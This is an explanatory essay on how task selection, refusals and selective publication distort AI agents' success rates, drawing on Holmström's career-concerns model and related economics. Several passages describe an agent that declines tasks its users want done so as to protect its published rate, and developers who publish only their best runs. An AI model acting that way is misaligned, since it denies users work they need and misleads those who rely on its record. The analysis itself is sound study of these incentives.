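# Reputation Incentives, Task Selection and the Track Records of AI Agents

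## What a track record counts and who selects the tasks

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task over many steps, such as searching files, writing and running code, or answering a customer's emails. Anyone deciding whether to give an agent work is likely to look at its track record, the published history of its results, usually summarized as a single success rate. That rate depends partly on the agent's ability, but also on which tasks it was offered, which it accepted, and which results someone chose to publish.

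A manager whose ability is still uncertain has reason to care what each result will lead others to believe. Economists call the effect on the manager's present choices career concerns, and in Bengt Holmström's model of it, managers choose projects partly for what the outcome will reveal. Zhang, Liu and van der Schaar (2025) extend the idea to AI in *Agents Require Metacognitive and Strategic Reasoning to Succeed*, which describes labour markets where agents decide for themselves which job offers to accept. An agent's reputation is the market's belief about its ability, updated on past outputs, client reviews and test scores. A bad result carries a "reputation cost" because it lowers future income. This is a forecast, and they acknowledge that humans still make most of the labour-market decisions that involve such agents.

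### One hundred offered tasks

In an invented example, customers offer an agent 100 tasks over a month. It accepts 60, declines 40, and completes 57. Its seller can truthfully advertise a success rate of 95%, counting only the tasks it accepted. The agent completed 57% of all the tasks customers needed done.

The two figures differ only in the denominator. The 100 *offered tasks* are all the tasks the agent could have taken on, including those it declined. *Coverage* is the share of offered tasks that the agent accepted and whose results were counted, here 60%. The *observed success rate* is successes divided by counted tasks, here 95%. Multiplying the two gives 0.60 × 0.95 = 0.57, the customer's figure. Neither percentage measures how well the agent would have done on all 100 tasks. The 95% excludes the 40 it declined, and in the 57% every refusal counts as a failure, although the agent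 might have managed some of those tasks. Statisticians can put bounds on the success rate for the missing 40 and sometimes correct for their absence, but not from the headline rate alone.

Machine-learning researchers use nearly the same pair of measures for models that may answer a question or abstain. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026), with N questions, C correct answers and E errors, the definitions are

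Coverage = (C + E) / N  and  Risk = E / (C + E).

The invented agent has C = 57, E = 3 and N = 100, so its coverage is 60% and its risk is 5%, which is one minus its observed success rate. An agent that declined every task would have zero coverage, and its risk would be undefined.

Intercom, which sells a customer-service agent called Fin, uses the same arithmetic. *Fin AI Agent automation rate* defines the "automation rate" as the "involvement rate" (coverage) times the "resolution rate" (observed success). If Fin takes part in 50% of eligible conversations and resolves 60% of those, it has automated 30%. When Intercom's system does not receive all of a business's conversations, it treats every conversation it does receive as one that involved Fin. Coverage then shows as 100% and the automation rate equals the resolution rate, simply because some of the offered tasks are missing from the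 count.

A success rate also does not show its *difficulty mix*, the proportions of easy and hard tasks behind it. In *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?*, Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues (2026) studied 33,596 pull requests, or proposed changes to a project's code, that five coding agents had submitted on GitHub. Project maintainers merged 84% of the documentation changes but only 55% of the changes meant to improve performance. OpenAI's Codex had a higher merge rate than Cognition's Devin in all 11 categories of work. But Devin's rate on documentation was 71% and Codex's on performance work was 68%, so Devin would have had the better overall record if it had submitted only documentation changes and Codex only performance changes. Merges and categories are only rough measures of success and difficulty, but Devin's own rate fell from 71% on documentation to 35% on performance, so a different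 mix of tasks could change its overall rate substantially.

### Four points at which tasks drop out

Selection can occur when a customer decides what work to offer, when the agent or its software declines a task, when someone abandons the work midway, and when someone decides which results to publish. Different people are involved at different points, including the customer, the developer who trains the model, and the business that builds the model into a product and configures it. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), Anthropic's published description of how it wants its Claude models to behave, calls that business the operator and allows it to restrict the model to certain tasks.

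Customers affect an agent's track record by choosing which tasks to offer it. Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its own engineers and researchers about their work with Claude and interviewed 53 of them. They tended to delegate tasks that were easy to check, self-contained, low-stakes or boring, and to keep design decisions for themselves. More than half said they could "fully delegate" at most 20% of their work. A success rate on such tasks probably overstates the agent's ability, though boring tasks are not always easy. In the invented case, customers might have had 130 tasks and kept the 30 hardest for their own staff. The agent's coverage would still be 60%, because it includes only tasks the agent was offered.

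Customers can also bias a measurement against AI through the tasks they choose to submit. METR (2026), a research group that evaluates AI systems, had software developers submit their own tasks, then randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. AI would probably have helped most on those tasks. The experiment measured time rather than success. METR estimated that AI cut task time by 18% for developers returning from an earlier study and by 4% for new recruits, though both confidence intervals included zero. It judged that the true saving was likely larger.

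**What the agent or its software declines.** When an agent declines a task, the operator has often made that decision in advance. In mid-2026 Fin's maker changed its count of conversations involving the agent to exclude those in which the agent was active but never had the opportunity to answer. In some of these, the operator had set rules that send certain topics straight to a human. In others, the agent had reached a usage limit, a human had stepped in, or the user had typed "Hi" and asked nothing.

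In Intercom's own example of 1,000 conversations, Fin is active in 750, gets the chance to answer in 500 and resolves 250. Its resolution rate was 250 out of 750, or 33%, under the old definition and is 250 out of 500, or 50%, under the new one. The change is sound, since a model cannot fail at a question it never received. The automation rate is 25% under both definitions. But a reader who compared an old resolution rate with a new one would see a gain of 17 percentage points even though Fin had resolved no more conversations.

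Marketplaces often count a job only once it has been accepted. In *Public Pact Scores*, Nimbus describes a reputation score for AI agents on the marketplace dealwork.ai. The score has three components: the share of accepted contracts that the agent completed, the share that ended in dispute, and the time to delivery. None of these includes jobs the agent never bid for.

**Abandoned tasks.** Suppose that users gave up halfway on the three tasks the invented agent failed, and that the seller leaves unfinished work out of the statistics. The record becomes 57 out of 57, while coverage falls from 60% to 57%. Users may give up for reasons that have little to do with the agent's ability. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. When a session ran into trouble, users who appeared to be novices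 abandoned it 19% of the time, compared with 5–7% for everyone else. A session counted as abandoned if it failed and the agent had written no code. Two operators with the same model could have different records because their users differ in patience or skill.

The success rate in the same sessions also depends heavily on how success is defined. Anthropic first excluded the 7.7% of sessions that had no clear goal. Among users of at least intermediate skill, 28–33% of the remaining sessions counted as successes if Anthropic required hard evidence such as passing tests, and 91–92% if partial success was enough. Ehsani and colleagues classified 562 agent pull requests on GitHub that maintainers had not merged and found that 228 had closed without any meaningful human attention. A merge rate counts those 228 against the agents, although no reviewer had found fault with the code.

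The developer usually decides which results to publish, and it can choose after seeing them. On *CoworkerBench* (2026), a test of agents on everyday office work, the best agent solved 68.2% of tasks on a single run. On the 94 tasks with three scored runs, it solved 84.0% at least once and 50.0% every time. A developer that published only the best run of each task could report 84%, even though a user could rely on the agent for only half of those tasks.

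Developers can make the same kind of choice among whole models. Chatbot Arena is a website that ranks models by the votes of visitors, who compare anonymous answers from two models and pick the better one. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the site had let a few developers test many variants in private and publish only the best-scoring one. Meta tested 27 before it released Llama 4. Scores depend partly on luck, so the highest of 27 will tend to overstate the quality of the variant that earned it, even if all 27 are equally good. Human freelancers on the marketplace Upwork benefit from a milder version of this selection. Upwork computes a freelancer's score over 6, 12 and 24 months and displays the best of the three (Upwork, *How is my Job Success Score calculated*).

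The problem takes a purer form in mathematics, where AI systems have solved well-known open problems but developers rarely disclose how many their systems attempted. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, call the announced solutions "a numerator without a denominator". To supply the denominator, they fixed a list of 68 unsolved problems in advance, gave each model the same budget and reported every result. Of the first five models, one solved 3% and the others none. Because the list is deliberately hard, the 3% does not estimate the success rate behind the announcements.

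### Prudent refusal and cherry-picking

An agent can be right to decline a task. Declining a task it would fail at spares the user the failure, and often the work of finding and repairing the damage. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the formal version of this idea to Chow, who in 1970 derived rules for weighing errors against the drawbacks of declining.

A simple version scores a success as 1 − τ, a failure as −τ and a refusal as zero, where τ is a number between 0 and 1 that rises with the harm a failure does. If the agent's chance of success on a task is p, the expected score from accepting is

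p(1 − τ) − (1 − p)τ = p − τ.

Accepting a task is worthwhile exactly when p is greater than τ. Suppose τ is 0.5, which means a failure does as much harm as a success does good. If the invented agent had a 30% chance of success on each of the 40 tasks it declined, accepting them would have added about 12 successes and 28 failures, so its users were better off with the refusals. If the chance was 70%, accepting them would have added about 28 successes and 12 failures, so the refusals left its users worse off.

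A user therefore wants the agent, or the system around it, to distinguish the cases the agent gets right from those it gets wrong. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 750 clinical audits, with questions such as whether an intensive-care patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. An oversight policy decided which of the agent's verdicts to accept automatically and which to send to a clinician. Working alone, GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5 were right about equally often, on 72.8% and 72.5% of cases. But errors were easier to catch in the system with Sonnet 5, which had to send only 29.6% of cases to human review to qualify at a reliability of 76%, compared with 39.2% for the system with GPT-5.4.

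*Cherry-picking* is the narrower case in which an agent declines a task because of the effect on its record. At τ = 0.5, a user would want the agent to take a task with a 70% chance of success. But if the agent has succeeded on 57 of 60 tasks, or 95%, taking this one would lower its expected record to 57.7 out of 61, or 94.6%. Any task with a chance of success below 95% would lower the expected rate. An agent protecting its published rate would therefore decline every task between 50% and 95%, even though its users would want those tasks done. Below 50%, a prudent agent would also decline, so an observer can't distinguish prudence from cherry-picking by that decision alone. The difference is whether the agent would still have declined if nobody had been keeping a record.

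Askell and Carlsmith want Claude to say openly when it is declining, even if it doesn't give its reasons. They also worry that training a model on rigid, cautious rules could teach it to care more about "covering myself" than about the needs of the person it is helping. That trait is close to cherry-picking tasks, though a model could have it without thinking about its success rate.

Do reputation incentives lead AI agents to refuse tasks to protect their records? And when does task selection, whatever its motive, mislead someone who reads the record? Answering one question does not answer the other. The developers in METR's experiment had no success rate to protect, but they held back tasks because they disliked working without AI, which made the estimate less reliable. An agent might also refuse tasks to protect its record, but a reader who saw all 100 offers and all 40 refusals could take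 them into account when interpreting its 95% success rate. Selection can mislead a *naive evaluator*, who reads the 95% as if no tasks had been left out.

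## Holmström's model of managers who choose their own projects

Holmström studied an employer who knows the odds of every project a manager undertakes and correctly revises its opinion of her after each result. He found that even so, the manager may avoid projects the employer would want, and that the projects she avoids are not necessarily the difficult ones.

Holmström wrote the paper in April 1982 for a volume honouring Lars Wahlbäck, rector of the Swedish School of Economics in Helsinki, but the volume remained unpublished. Sixteen years later Patrick Bolton, an editor of the *Review of Economic Studies*, suggested printing the paper, and it appeared there almost unchanged as Holmström (1999), *Managerial Incentive Problems*. Economists cite it as either 1982 or 1999.

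The better-known part of the paper is about effort. Eugene Fama had argued in 1980 that managers often need no explicit incentive contracts, because poor results will hurt them in the labour market. In Holmström's version, a manager's output is the sum of her talent, her effort and luck. Employers see only the total, and they pay her in advance what they expect her to produce. Working harder today raises her pay only later, by making her look more talented. Employers anticipate her effort and subtract it when they judge her talent, but she has to make it anyway, because with any less she would look less talented than she is. The incentive fades as employers learn her true ability, and it survives in the long run only if that ability keeps changing. Fama's conclusion holds in full only if she is also indifferent to risk and values future income as much as present income. Hart and Holmström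 (1987), in *Theory of Contracts*, call such assumptions "very special and implausible", but they cite some evidence that reputation does discipline people. In a study of oil-drilling partnerships, Wolfson found that the managing partners completed more wells than their short-run interests favoured, though investors still priced in a remaining conflict of interest.

### Expected reputation is the same for every project

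Career concerns make the manager work harder in the paper's effort model, but they make her turn down useful work in its model of project choice.

Holmström started from a common complaint that managers, particularly young ones, take too few risks. In earlier models, the cause was pay, since a manager whose income depends on profits will be wary of risky projects. He doubted that this was the reason in a large company, where shareholders gain almost nothing from having a manager share their risk. They could pay her a fixed salary and ask her to choose whatever is best for the firm. But even on a fixed salary she would care about her reputation, because rival employers will bid for a manager who looks talented, and every investment she makes is a test of her talent.

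In the model, a manager is either talented or not. She and her employer both believe that she is talented with probability q, which is her reputation. A project succeeds with probability lT if she is talented and with a lower probability lN if she is not. Its overall chance of success is

p = q·lT + (1 − q)·lN.

The manager knows no more about her own talent than the employer does, but only she knows which projects are available. If she proposes one, she must show the employer its true odds and payoffs. She can also claim that she found nothing worth proposing, even if she did.

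If the project succeeds, Bayes' rule changes her reputation from q to q·lT/p. If it fails, her reputation becomes q(1 − lT)/(1 − p). Weighting each result by its probability gives her expected reputation after the project:

p × q·lT/p + (1 − p) × q(1 − lT)/(1 − p) = q·lT + q(1 − lT) = q.

Both lT and lN drop out, so her expected reputation after any project equals her current reputation. This must hold for any evaluator who updates correctly, because an employer that expected its opinion of her to rise should already have raised it.

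The table applies the formulas to three invented projects for a manager whose reputation is 0.5.

| Project | Chance if talented | Chance if untalented | Overall chance | Reputation after success | Reputation after failure | Expected reputation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informative | 90% | 50% | 70% | 0.643 | 0.167 | 0.5 |
| Easy | 95% | 90% | 92.5% | 0.514 | 0.333 | 0.5 |
| Hard | 10% | 5% | 7.5% | 0.667 | 0.486 | 0.5 |

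The manager will very probably succeed on the easy project, but success barely improves her reputation, since an untalented manager would very probably have succeeded too. She will very probably fail on the hard project, and failure barely harms her reputation. The informative project changes her reputation a lot, whether she succeeds or fails.

Holmström assumes that the manager's future pay is proportional to her reputation. If she is indifferent to risk, she then has no preference among the three projects and doing nothing, so the firm can expect her to propose whichever project it prefers.

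A risk-averse manager would rather propose nothing, because every project makes her pay less certain and none raises its expected value. Suppose she values a reputation at its square root, a standard way to model someone to whom a loss matters more than an equal gain. Proposing nothing leaves her with a certain reputation of 0.5. The easy and hard projects are each worth about as much to her as a certain reputation of 0.499, and the informative project is worth only as much as 0.467. If she had to choose between the hard project and the informative one, she would choose the hard one, even though it fails 92.5% of the time and the informative one succeeds 70% of the time.

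A formula for the spread of her possible reputations shows why. Its standard deviation is

q(1 − q)(lT − lN) / √(p(1 − p)).

This value is 0.218 for the informative project and 0.047 for both the easy and the hard project. The difference comes mainly from the gap between lT and lN, which is 40 percentage points for the informative project and 5 for the others, while difficulty affects only p.

The spread also shrinks as the employer becomes more certain of the manager's ability, because the factor q(1 − q) is largest when q is 0.5 and falls as q approaches 0 or 1. For a manager with a reputation of 0.95, the informative project has a standard deviation of only 0.058. This may partly explain why firms complain most about young managers, whose ability they know least about.

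The firm judges the same projects differently. It cares about the overall chance of success, p, and how much money each outcome brings, but the money gained or lost does not affect the manager's reputation. Given p, the firm has no use for lT unless it wants to learn how able she is so it can place her in the right job. Holmström concludes that she needs some personal stake in the financial result. He suggests that a stock option might suit her better than a share of the firm, because an option pays out if things go well and costs her nothing if they go badly. He leaves a proper analysis of this to others.

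The result also changes the earlier account of cherry-picking. An agent that protects a 95% success rate would decline all three projects in the table, because even the easy one has less than a 95% chance of success. Holmström's manager is almost indifferent between the easy and hard projects, because her employer takes the odds of success into account, but she avoids the informative one. Publishing each task's difficulty alongside the result would therefore remove the reason to avoid hard tasks, but a risk-averse worker would still have a reason to avoid the tasks from which an evaluator would learn most.

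A project can even become more threatening to a reputation as it becomes more likely to succeed. Lukyanov and Vlasova (2025), in *Endogenous Vindication*, describe an expert whose certificate a client needs before starting a project, such as an engineer who must approve a proposed change. The project succeeds only if the expert's assessment is right and the client makes enough effort. A failure is weak evidence against the expert if the client made little effort, but stronger evidence if the client worked hard, because the expert's judgement is then the more likely cause.

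Suppose a talented expert's favourable assessments are right 90% of the time, an untalented expert's are right 60% of the time, and the expert's reputation is 0.5. A success raises it to 0.6 however hard the client works. If the client's effort gives a sound project a 50% chance of success, a failure lowers the expert's reputation to 0.44. If it gives a sound project a 90% chance, a failure lowers the expert's reputation to 0.29. The greater effort raises the project's overall chance of success from 37.5% to 67.5%, but it also more than triples the reputation lost in a failure. Lukyanov and Vlasova prove that, for this reason, making effort easier for clients can lead a risk-averse expert to withhold certificates permanently. They don't claim that this usually happens.

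### When only the manager knows the odds

In the model so far, the employer learns a project's true odds as soon as the manager proposes it. Holmström then gave an example in which the manager can't prove what she knows, and even a manager who is indifferent to risk turns projects down.

A single project earns the firm 1 if it succeeds and loses it 1 if it fails. An untalented manager succeeds half the time, while a talented manager succeeds with probability s, which is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The manager learns s before deciding whether to invest, but she doesn't know whether she is talented. The employer learns only whether she invested and, if she did, whether the project succeeded.

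The firm's expected gain from the project is q(2s − 1), so it wants her to invest whenever s is above 0.5. Suppose her reputation is 0.5 and the employer expects her to follow that rule. Among the projects she takes on, s will average 0.75, and the employer uses this average because it can't see the actual figure. A success therefore raises her reputation to

(0.5 × 0.75) / (0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.6.

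A failure lowers it to

(0.5 × 0.25) / (0.5 × 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.333.

If she declines, her reputation stays at 0.5, because talented and untalented managers receive the same kinds of signal. (Declining would reveal something if they did not, which changes the analysis considerably.)

Now suppose she sees that s is 0.6. Her chance of success, averaged over the cases where she is and isn't talented, is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 55%. If she invests, her expected reputation is 0.55 × 0.6 + 0.45 × 0.333 = 0.48. She does better by declining, although investing would have gained the firm 0.1 on average.

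She breaks even at a 62.5% chance of success (s = 0.75), which is also the average chance across the projects the employer expects her to take. Her expected reputation is still constant for the average project, but she knows whether hers is better or worse than average. If hers is worse and it fails, the employer will judge her too harshly because the employer will assume she had better odds than she did.

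So she invests only when s is above 0.75. Once the employer realizes this, it assumes that the projects she takes have an average s of 0.875, and judges a failure even more harshly. She then invests only when s is above 0.875. Each time the employer adjusts to her new cutoff, the cutoff moves half the remaining distance towards 1, whatever her initial reputation.

| Cutoff for s that the employer expects | Share of projects undertaken | Success rate on those projects | Firm's average gain per project offered | Cutoff the manager then prefers |
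|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 50% | 62.5% | 0.125 | 0.75 |
| 0.75 | 25% | 68.8% | 0.094 | 0.875 |
| 0.875 | 12.5% | 71.9% | 0.055 | 0.938 |
| 0.938 | 6.25% | 73.4% | 0.029 | 0.969 |

The three middle columns assume that the manager keeps to the cutoff the employer expects. Holmström looked directly for a cutoff that the manager would keep to once the employer expected it, instead of going through these rounds one by one. He showed that the only such cutoff is s = 1, at which the manager never invests.

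In the terms used for AI agents' track records, coverage halves in every row while the observed success rate rises. Someone who saw only the success rate would think the manager's choices were improving, even though the firm's gain from having her choose is disappearing.

Holmström called this a "lemons" problem after George Akerlof's 1970 model of the used-car market, in which buyers who can't judge a car will pay only what an average car is worth. Owners of the better cars withdraw, the average falls, and more owners withdraw. In Holmström's example, the weaker projects drop out instead. This raises the average the remaining projects have to beat, so the next weakest drop out too.

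The complete shutdown depends on the manager having no stake in the project itself. Suppose she received 2% of its gains and losses and, as in Holmström's example, had one later period of pay to think about. The cutoff would then settle at about 0.8 instead of rising to 1. With a 10% stake it would settle at about 0.58, close to the 0.5 the firm wants. A manager with a longer career ahead of her would need a larger stake to reach the same cutoffs. Modest concern for the outcome would therefore prevent a complete shutdown, but the cutoff would still be higher than the firm wants.

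Another remedy is to have someone else check what the manager knows about a project. Holmström suggested that this might help explain why firms have detailed, centralized procedures for approving investments. Those procedures may serve as much to evaluate managers fairly as to control which projects go ahead.

### When pay is not proportional to reputation

Both of Holmström's examples assume that pay rises in a straight line with reputation. He thought this might overstate the problem, because pay could instead be convex, meaning that a gain in reputation raises it by more than an equal loss lowers it. This can happen when employers assign people to jobs according to their apparent ability. Suppose a junior job pays 0.5 to anyone, while a senior job pays a manager her reputation. A manager who starts with a reputation of 0.5 will take the senior job if her reputation rises and the junior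 job if it falls. The informative project from the earlier table now brings her expected pay of

0.7 × 0.643 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.60.

The easy project brings 0.51, and doing nothing brings 0.5. The manager would choose the project that reveals most about her, even if she were moderately risk-averse.

In other labour markets, pay may instead flatten out as expected output rises. *Motivation Under Monopsony* (2026) models a worker of unknown ability in a market where employers do not fully compete. With full competition, the value of her future employment rises in a straight line with her expected output, as in Holmström's example. With weaker competition, a bad performance lowers that value more than a good one raises it. Even a worker who is indifferent to risk would then have a reason to avoid informative projects. Similarly, the expert in Lukyanov and Vlasova's model may withhold certificates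 if the benefit from reputation flattens out as reputation rises, but releases every certificate a client would use if the benefit rises in a straight line or increasingly steeply.

Holmström also allowed that a manager might know more about her talent than the firm does. For example, a manager might have a reputation of 0.5 but be certain that she is talented. She has a 90% chance of success on the informative project, so she can expect a reputation of 0.9 × 0.643 + 0.1 × 0.167 = 0.60. If she were certain that she was untalented, she could expect only 0.40. An undervalued manager would therefore seek out the informative project to prove herself. Employers might then treat willingness to take risks as evidence of talent, which would encourage other managers to take risks too.

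In later models, private knowledge of this kind can also produce too much risk-taking. In *Career Concerns and Excessive Risk Taking*, a manager can stay in an established market with a known return or enter an untested one, where success depends partly on her talent. If she privately knows her ability, she enters the new market more often than is best for the firm.

Caruana and Celentani (2002), in *Career Concerns and Contingent Compensation*, found that whether managers invest too much or too little depends on their initial reputation. In their model, good managers can always foresee whether a project will succeed, and bad ones never can. Managers discover which kind they are once they start work, but firms do not. Early in their careers, managers with a low reputation invest too much, those with an intermediate reputation invest too little, and those with a high reputation invest efficiently.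 Tying pay to a project's result only partly corrects the problem. A firm may even have to pay a manager generously after a poor result to make her willing to take decisions that could damage her career. Caruana and Celentani suggest that this may explain "golden parachutes", the large payments that some executives receive when they lose their jobs.

Reputation also affects which projects a person accepts over a longer career. *Reputation, Learning and Project Choice in Frictional Economies* (Pourbabaee, 2022) models someone of unknown ability who comes across projects at random and can see how good each one is. She accepts a project when her reputation is above a certain level, which differs by type of project. As offers become more frequent, she accepts high-quality projects over a wider range of reputations, while the range for low-quality projects can first widen and then narrow. How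 choosy she is therefore depends partly on how much other work is available, so a refusal in a busy market may not mean the same thing as one in a quiet market.

### The sequel on overinvestment

Holmström's risk-averse manager would like insurance against damage to her reputation, but his first paper did not work out what contract a firm would offer her. Holmström and Ricart i Costa (1986) worked out that contract in *Managerial Incentives and Capital Management* and found the opposite problem, that the manager invests too much.

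The best contract in their model protects the manager if she comes to seem less able. But her pay has to rise if she comes to seem more able, because otherwise another employer would hire her away. Her wage therefore works like a financial option on her reputation.

The junior and senior jobs in the earlier example produce the same pattern of pay. Suppose a firm guarantees the manager a wage of 0.5 and has to match outside offers if her reputation rises above that. The informative project again raises her expected pay from 0.5 to 0.60. Suppose also that the project earns the firm 1 if it succeeds and costs it 3 if it fails. With a 70% chance of success, the firm loses 0.2 on average. The manager would still want the project, because the firm bears the financial loss and the contract protects her pay if her reputation falls.

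Holmström and Ricart i Costa conclude that firms will often have to ration capital, limiting how much a manager can invest even when she reports good opportunities. They find rationing strictly better than charging managers an internal price for capital and letting them decide how much to use. They offer this result as one reason so many companies set investment budgets centrally.

Hart and Holmström later explained that the conflict arises because managers see investments as experiments that reveal their competence, while shareholders look at the financial returns. A project can do well by one measure and badly by the other. Holmström and Ricart i Costa wrote, in a sentence that Caruana and Celentani quote, that here "reputation is the source rather than the resolution of incentive problems," whereas Fama had expected reputation to solve them. Managers whose contracts leave them bearing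 the risk to their reputations avoid informative projects and so invest too little, while those whose contracts insure them against that risk seek such projects out and invest too much.

Campbell, Chan and Marino (1988), in *Incentive Contracts for Managers Who Discover and Manage Investment Projects*, point out that ability in the 1986 model affects how well a project turns out but not how well the manager can judge it beforehand. The employer therefore can't learn anything about her from her decision to invest or decline, as an evaluator of track records would want to. Campbell and colleagues assumed instead that able managers are also better at finding good projects. A manager who sees a promising project then learns something favourable about herself, and the employer can infer part of this from her decision to go ahead.

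The employer still can't tell whether the project was barely worth doing or excellent. A manager with an excellent project is undervalued, and a rival firm can attract her by offering a lower fixed wage and a larger share of the returns. Another rival can then offer an even larger share, so no contract based only on results is stable.

Campbell and colleagues' solution is to have the manager commit to a performance target before she starts. A higher target entitles her to a larger share of any returns above it, but also makes those returns harder to reach. Managers with better projects therefore choose higher targets, and the employer can tell from the target how good the manager believes her project is. If managers are indifferent to risk, they then invest in exactly the projects worth undertaking.

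## What a refusal reveals, and when experts turn work away

A refusal is evidence about an agent's ability only if able and weak agents refuse at different rates. They do in Campbell and colleagues' model, but not in Holmström's example with private odds, where declining leaves a manager's reputation unchanged.

Even a refusal that reveals nothing can limit what an evaluator learns later. Lashkery and Lukyanov (2026), in *Reputation without a Control Group*, describe a technical adviser who can either withhold a project or release it to a team with a warning that it will be difficult. Nobody, including the adviser, knows how good her judgement is, so withholding a project does not affect her reputation. A team that knows the standard procedure will try it, and the result shows whether her warning was right. A team that doesn't know it may pay for a more intensive method that works either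 way, so the result shows little about her judgement. A team can learn the procedure by watching the previous team use it, and otherwise has to reconstruct it at extra cost.

Lashkery and Lukyanov construct an equilibrium in which the adviser lets a team test one warning. If her reputation improves, she withholds the next project. The team after that has never seen the procedure, so it chooses the intensive method and her judgement goes largely untested. They prove that this can happen but don't estimate how often it does.

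### Three evaluators of the same agent

In an invented example, half of agents are able and half are weak. Each week there is a 50% chance that a customer offers an agent a task. The agent can tell whether the task is promising, with a 90% chance of success, or doubtful, with a 30% chance. Of the tasks offered to able agents, 70% are promising, compared with 40% for weak agents. Both kinds of agent accept promising tasks and decline doubtful ones.

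Able and weak agents therefore both succeed on 90% of the tasks they accept, so an observer can tell them apart only by how often they refuse. Able agents decline 30% of offers, and weak agents decline 60%.

One evaluator sees every offer, refusal and result, and starts with a 0.5 probability that the agent is able. An acceptance raises that probability to 0.7/(0.7 + 0.4) = 0.636, and a refusal lowers it to 0.3/(0.3 + 0.6) = 0.333.

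Another evaluator sees only results, but knows how often customers make offers and how often each kind of agent declines. A week without a result could mean a refusal or no offer. Able agents have no result in 65% of weeks and weak agents in 80%, so seeing no result lowers the evaluator's probability that the agent is able from 0.5 to 0.65/(0.65 + 0.8) = 0.448.

The naive evaluator also sees only results, but assumes that agents accept every task. An able agent that did so would succeed on 72% of tasks and a weak one on 54%. The naive evaluator therefore raises the belief to 0.571 after a success, lowers it to 0.378 after a failure, and ignores blank weeks.

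| What happens in a week | How often | Belief if refusals are visible | Belief if the evaluator allows for hidden refusals | Naive belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent accepts and succeeds | 24.75% | 0.636 | 0.636 | 0.571 |
| Agent accepts and fails | 2.75% | 0.636 | 0.636 | 0.378 |
| Agent declines | 22.5% | 0.333 | 0.448 | 0.5 |
| No offer | 50% | 0.5 | 0.448 | 0.5 |
| Average belief | | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.514 |

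Only the naive evaluator is wrong on average. The other two apply Bayes' rule to a correct account of how agents behave, so their average belief stays at 0.5, the true share of able agents. The naive error is small after one week, but it accumulates. After nine successes and one failure, the naive evaluator is 89% sure that the agent is able, although weak and able agents are equally likely to produce those ten results. The evaluator who sees refusals can distinguish weak agents from able ones. This evaluator is 94% sure that the agent is able if it declined four tasks while completing that record, about as many as an able agent would, but less than 1% sure if it declined 15, as a typical weak agent would.

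An evaluator who allows for hidden refusals is right on average but knows less than one who sees them, because a refusal looks the same as a quiet week. Lukyanov and Vlasova prove a similar result for an expert who releases or withholds certificates. If lower project rewards lead the expert to withhold more, the public record becomes a "garbling" of the fuller one, meaning that someone could produce it by deleting entries without knowing the expert's ability. Even a skilled evaluator cannot recover the lost information from the shorter record.

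An evaluator also needs the right figures to be right on average. One who wrongly thought that customers made an offer every week would treat every blank week as a refusal, and the average belief would fall to 0.417.

The agents so far have followed a fixed rule, but an agent that chose tasks only to improve its reputation would behave differently with each evaluator. With the naive evaluator, accepting a doubtful task would give it an expected reputation of 0.3 × 0.571 + 0.7 × 0.378 = 0.436, compared with 0.5 for declining, so it would decline. If the evaluator could see refusals, declining would give it only 0.333, so it would accept every doubtful task. With an evaluator who allowed for hidden refusals, it would end up accepting about half of them.

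The doubtful tasks fail 70% of the time, so a customer who is harmed as much by a failure as helped by a success would want the agent to decline them all. So although publishing refusals makes the record easier to read, it can also push agents to accept work they should decline.

### The mechanic who avoids necessary repairs

*Bad Reputation* (Ely and Välimäki, 2003) presents a model in which concern for reputation destroys the market, whereas in most economic models it makes people behave better. The paper uses the example of a car mechanic. *When is Reputation Bad?* (Ely, Fudenberg and Levine, 2008) sets out the argument in steps.

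Every car needs either a new engine or a tune-up, with equal probability, and only the mechanic can tell which. Honest mechanics want what their customers want, while dishonest ones replace the engine every time. Each new customer can see which repairs the mechanic has done, but not whether the cars needed them. Suppose the right repair is worth 1 to the customer, the wrong one is worth −2, and one mechanic in 100 is dishonest.

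An honest mechanic who always does the right repair will replace the engine in half the cars, while a dishonest one will replace it in every car. Each replacement therefore doubles the odds that a mechanic is dishonest, and a single tune-up proves that he is honest. With these payoffs, customers will hire a mechanic as long as the probability that he is dishonest is at most two-thirds. Eight replacements in a row raise that probability from 1% to 72%, so customers stop hiring him.

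Suppose an honest mechanic has replaced seven engines in a row and finds that the eighth car needs one too. If he replaces it, he will never work again. If he does a tune-up instead, he fails this customer but proves his honesty to all later ones. *Reputation in Markets*, an MIT lecture by Wolitzky (2024), derives how patient he must be to prefer the tune-up. With these payoffs, he prefers it if he values a benefit from the next job more than 75% as much as the same benefit today.

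The eighth customer can foresee this. An honest mechanic will do a tune-up and a dishonest one will replace the engine, whatever the car needs. Either way the repair is right only half the time, and the customer expects to lose 0.5. So nobody hires a mechanic who has replaced seven engines. That means the seventh engine ends his career, so a mechanic who has replaced six has the same reason to avoid replacing another. The seventh customer foresees that and doesn't hire him either. The same reasoning applies to each earlier customer, back to the first, even though 99% of mechanics are honest.

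This version assumes that customers always hire a mechanic once they know he is honest. Without that assumption, some hiring can still occur, but Wolitzky explains that an honest mechanic's average payoff still approaches zero as the mechanic becomes more patient.

The honest mechanic turns away engine work because dishonest mechanics do too much of it. Similarly, if bad AI agents were known for accepting everything, a good one could prove itself by turning down tasks it would have completed. It would instead accept tasks it expected to fail if bad agents were known for refusing.

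Ely and colleagues found that the market collapses only if customers are free not to hire, and if any behaviour that would persuade them to hire carries some risk of looking dishonest. Letting customers see how the repairs turned out prevents the collapse only if that information is perfectly accurate. The market would also keep going if a large enough share of mechanics always did the right repair, even against their own interests. But if these mechanics and the dishonest ones are both rare, the first group must be vastly larger than the second.

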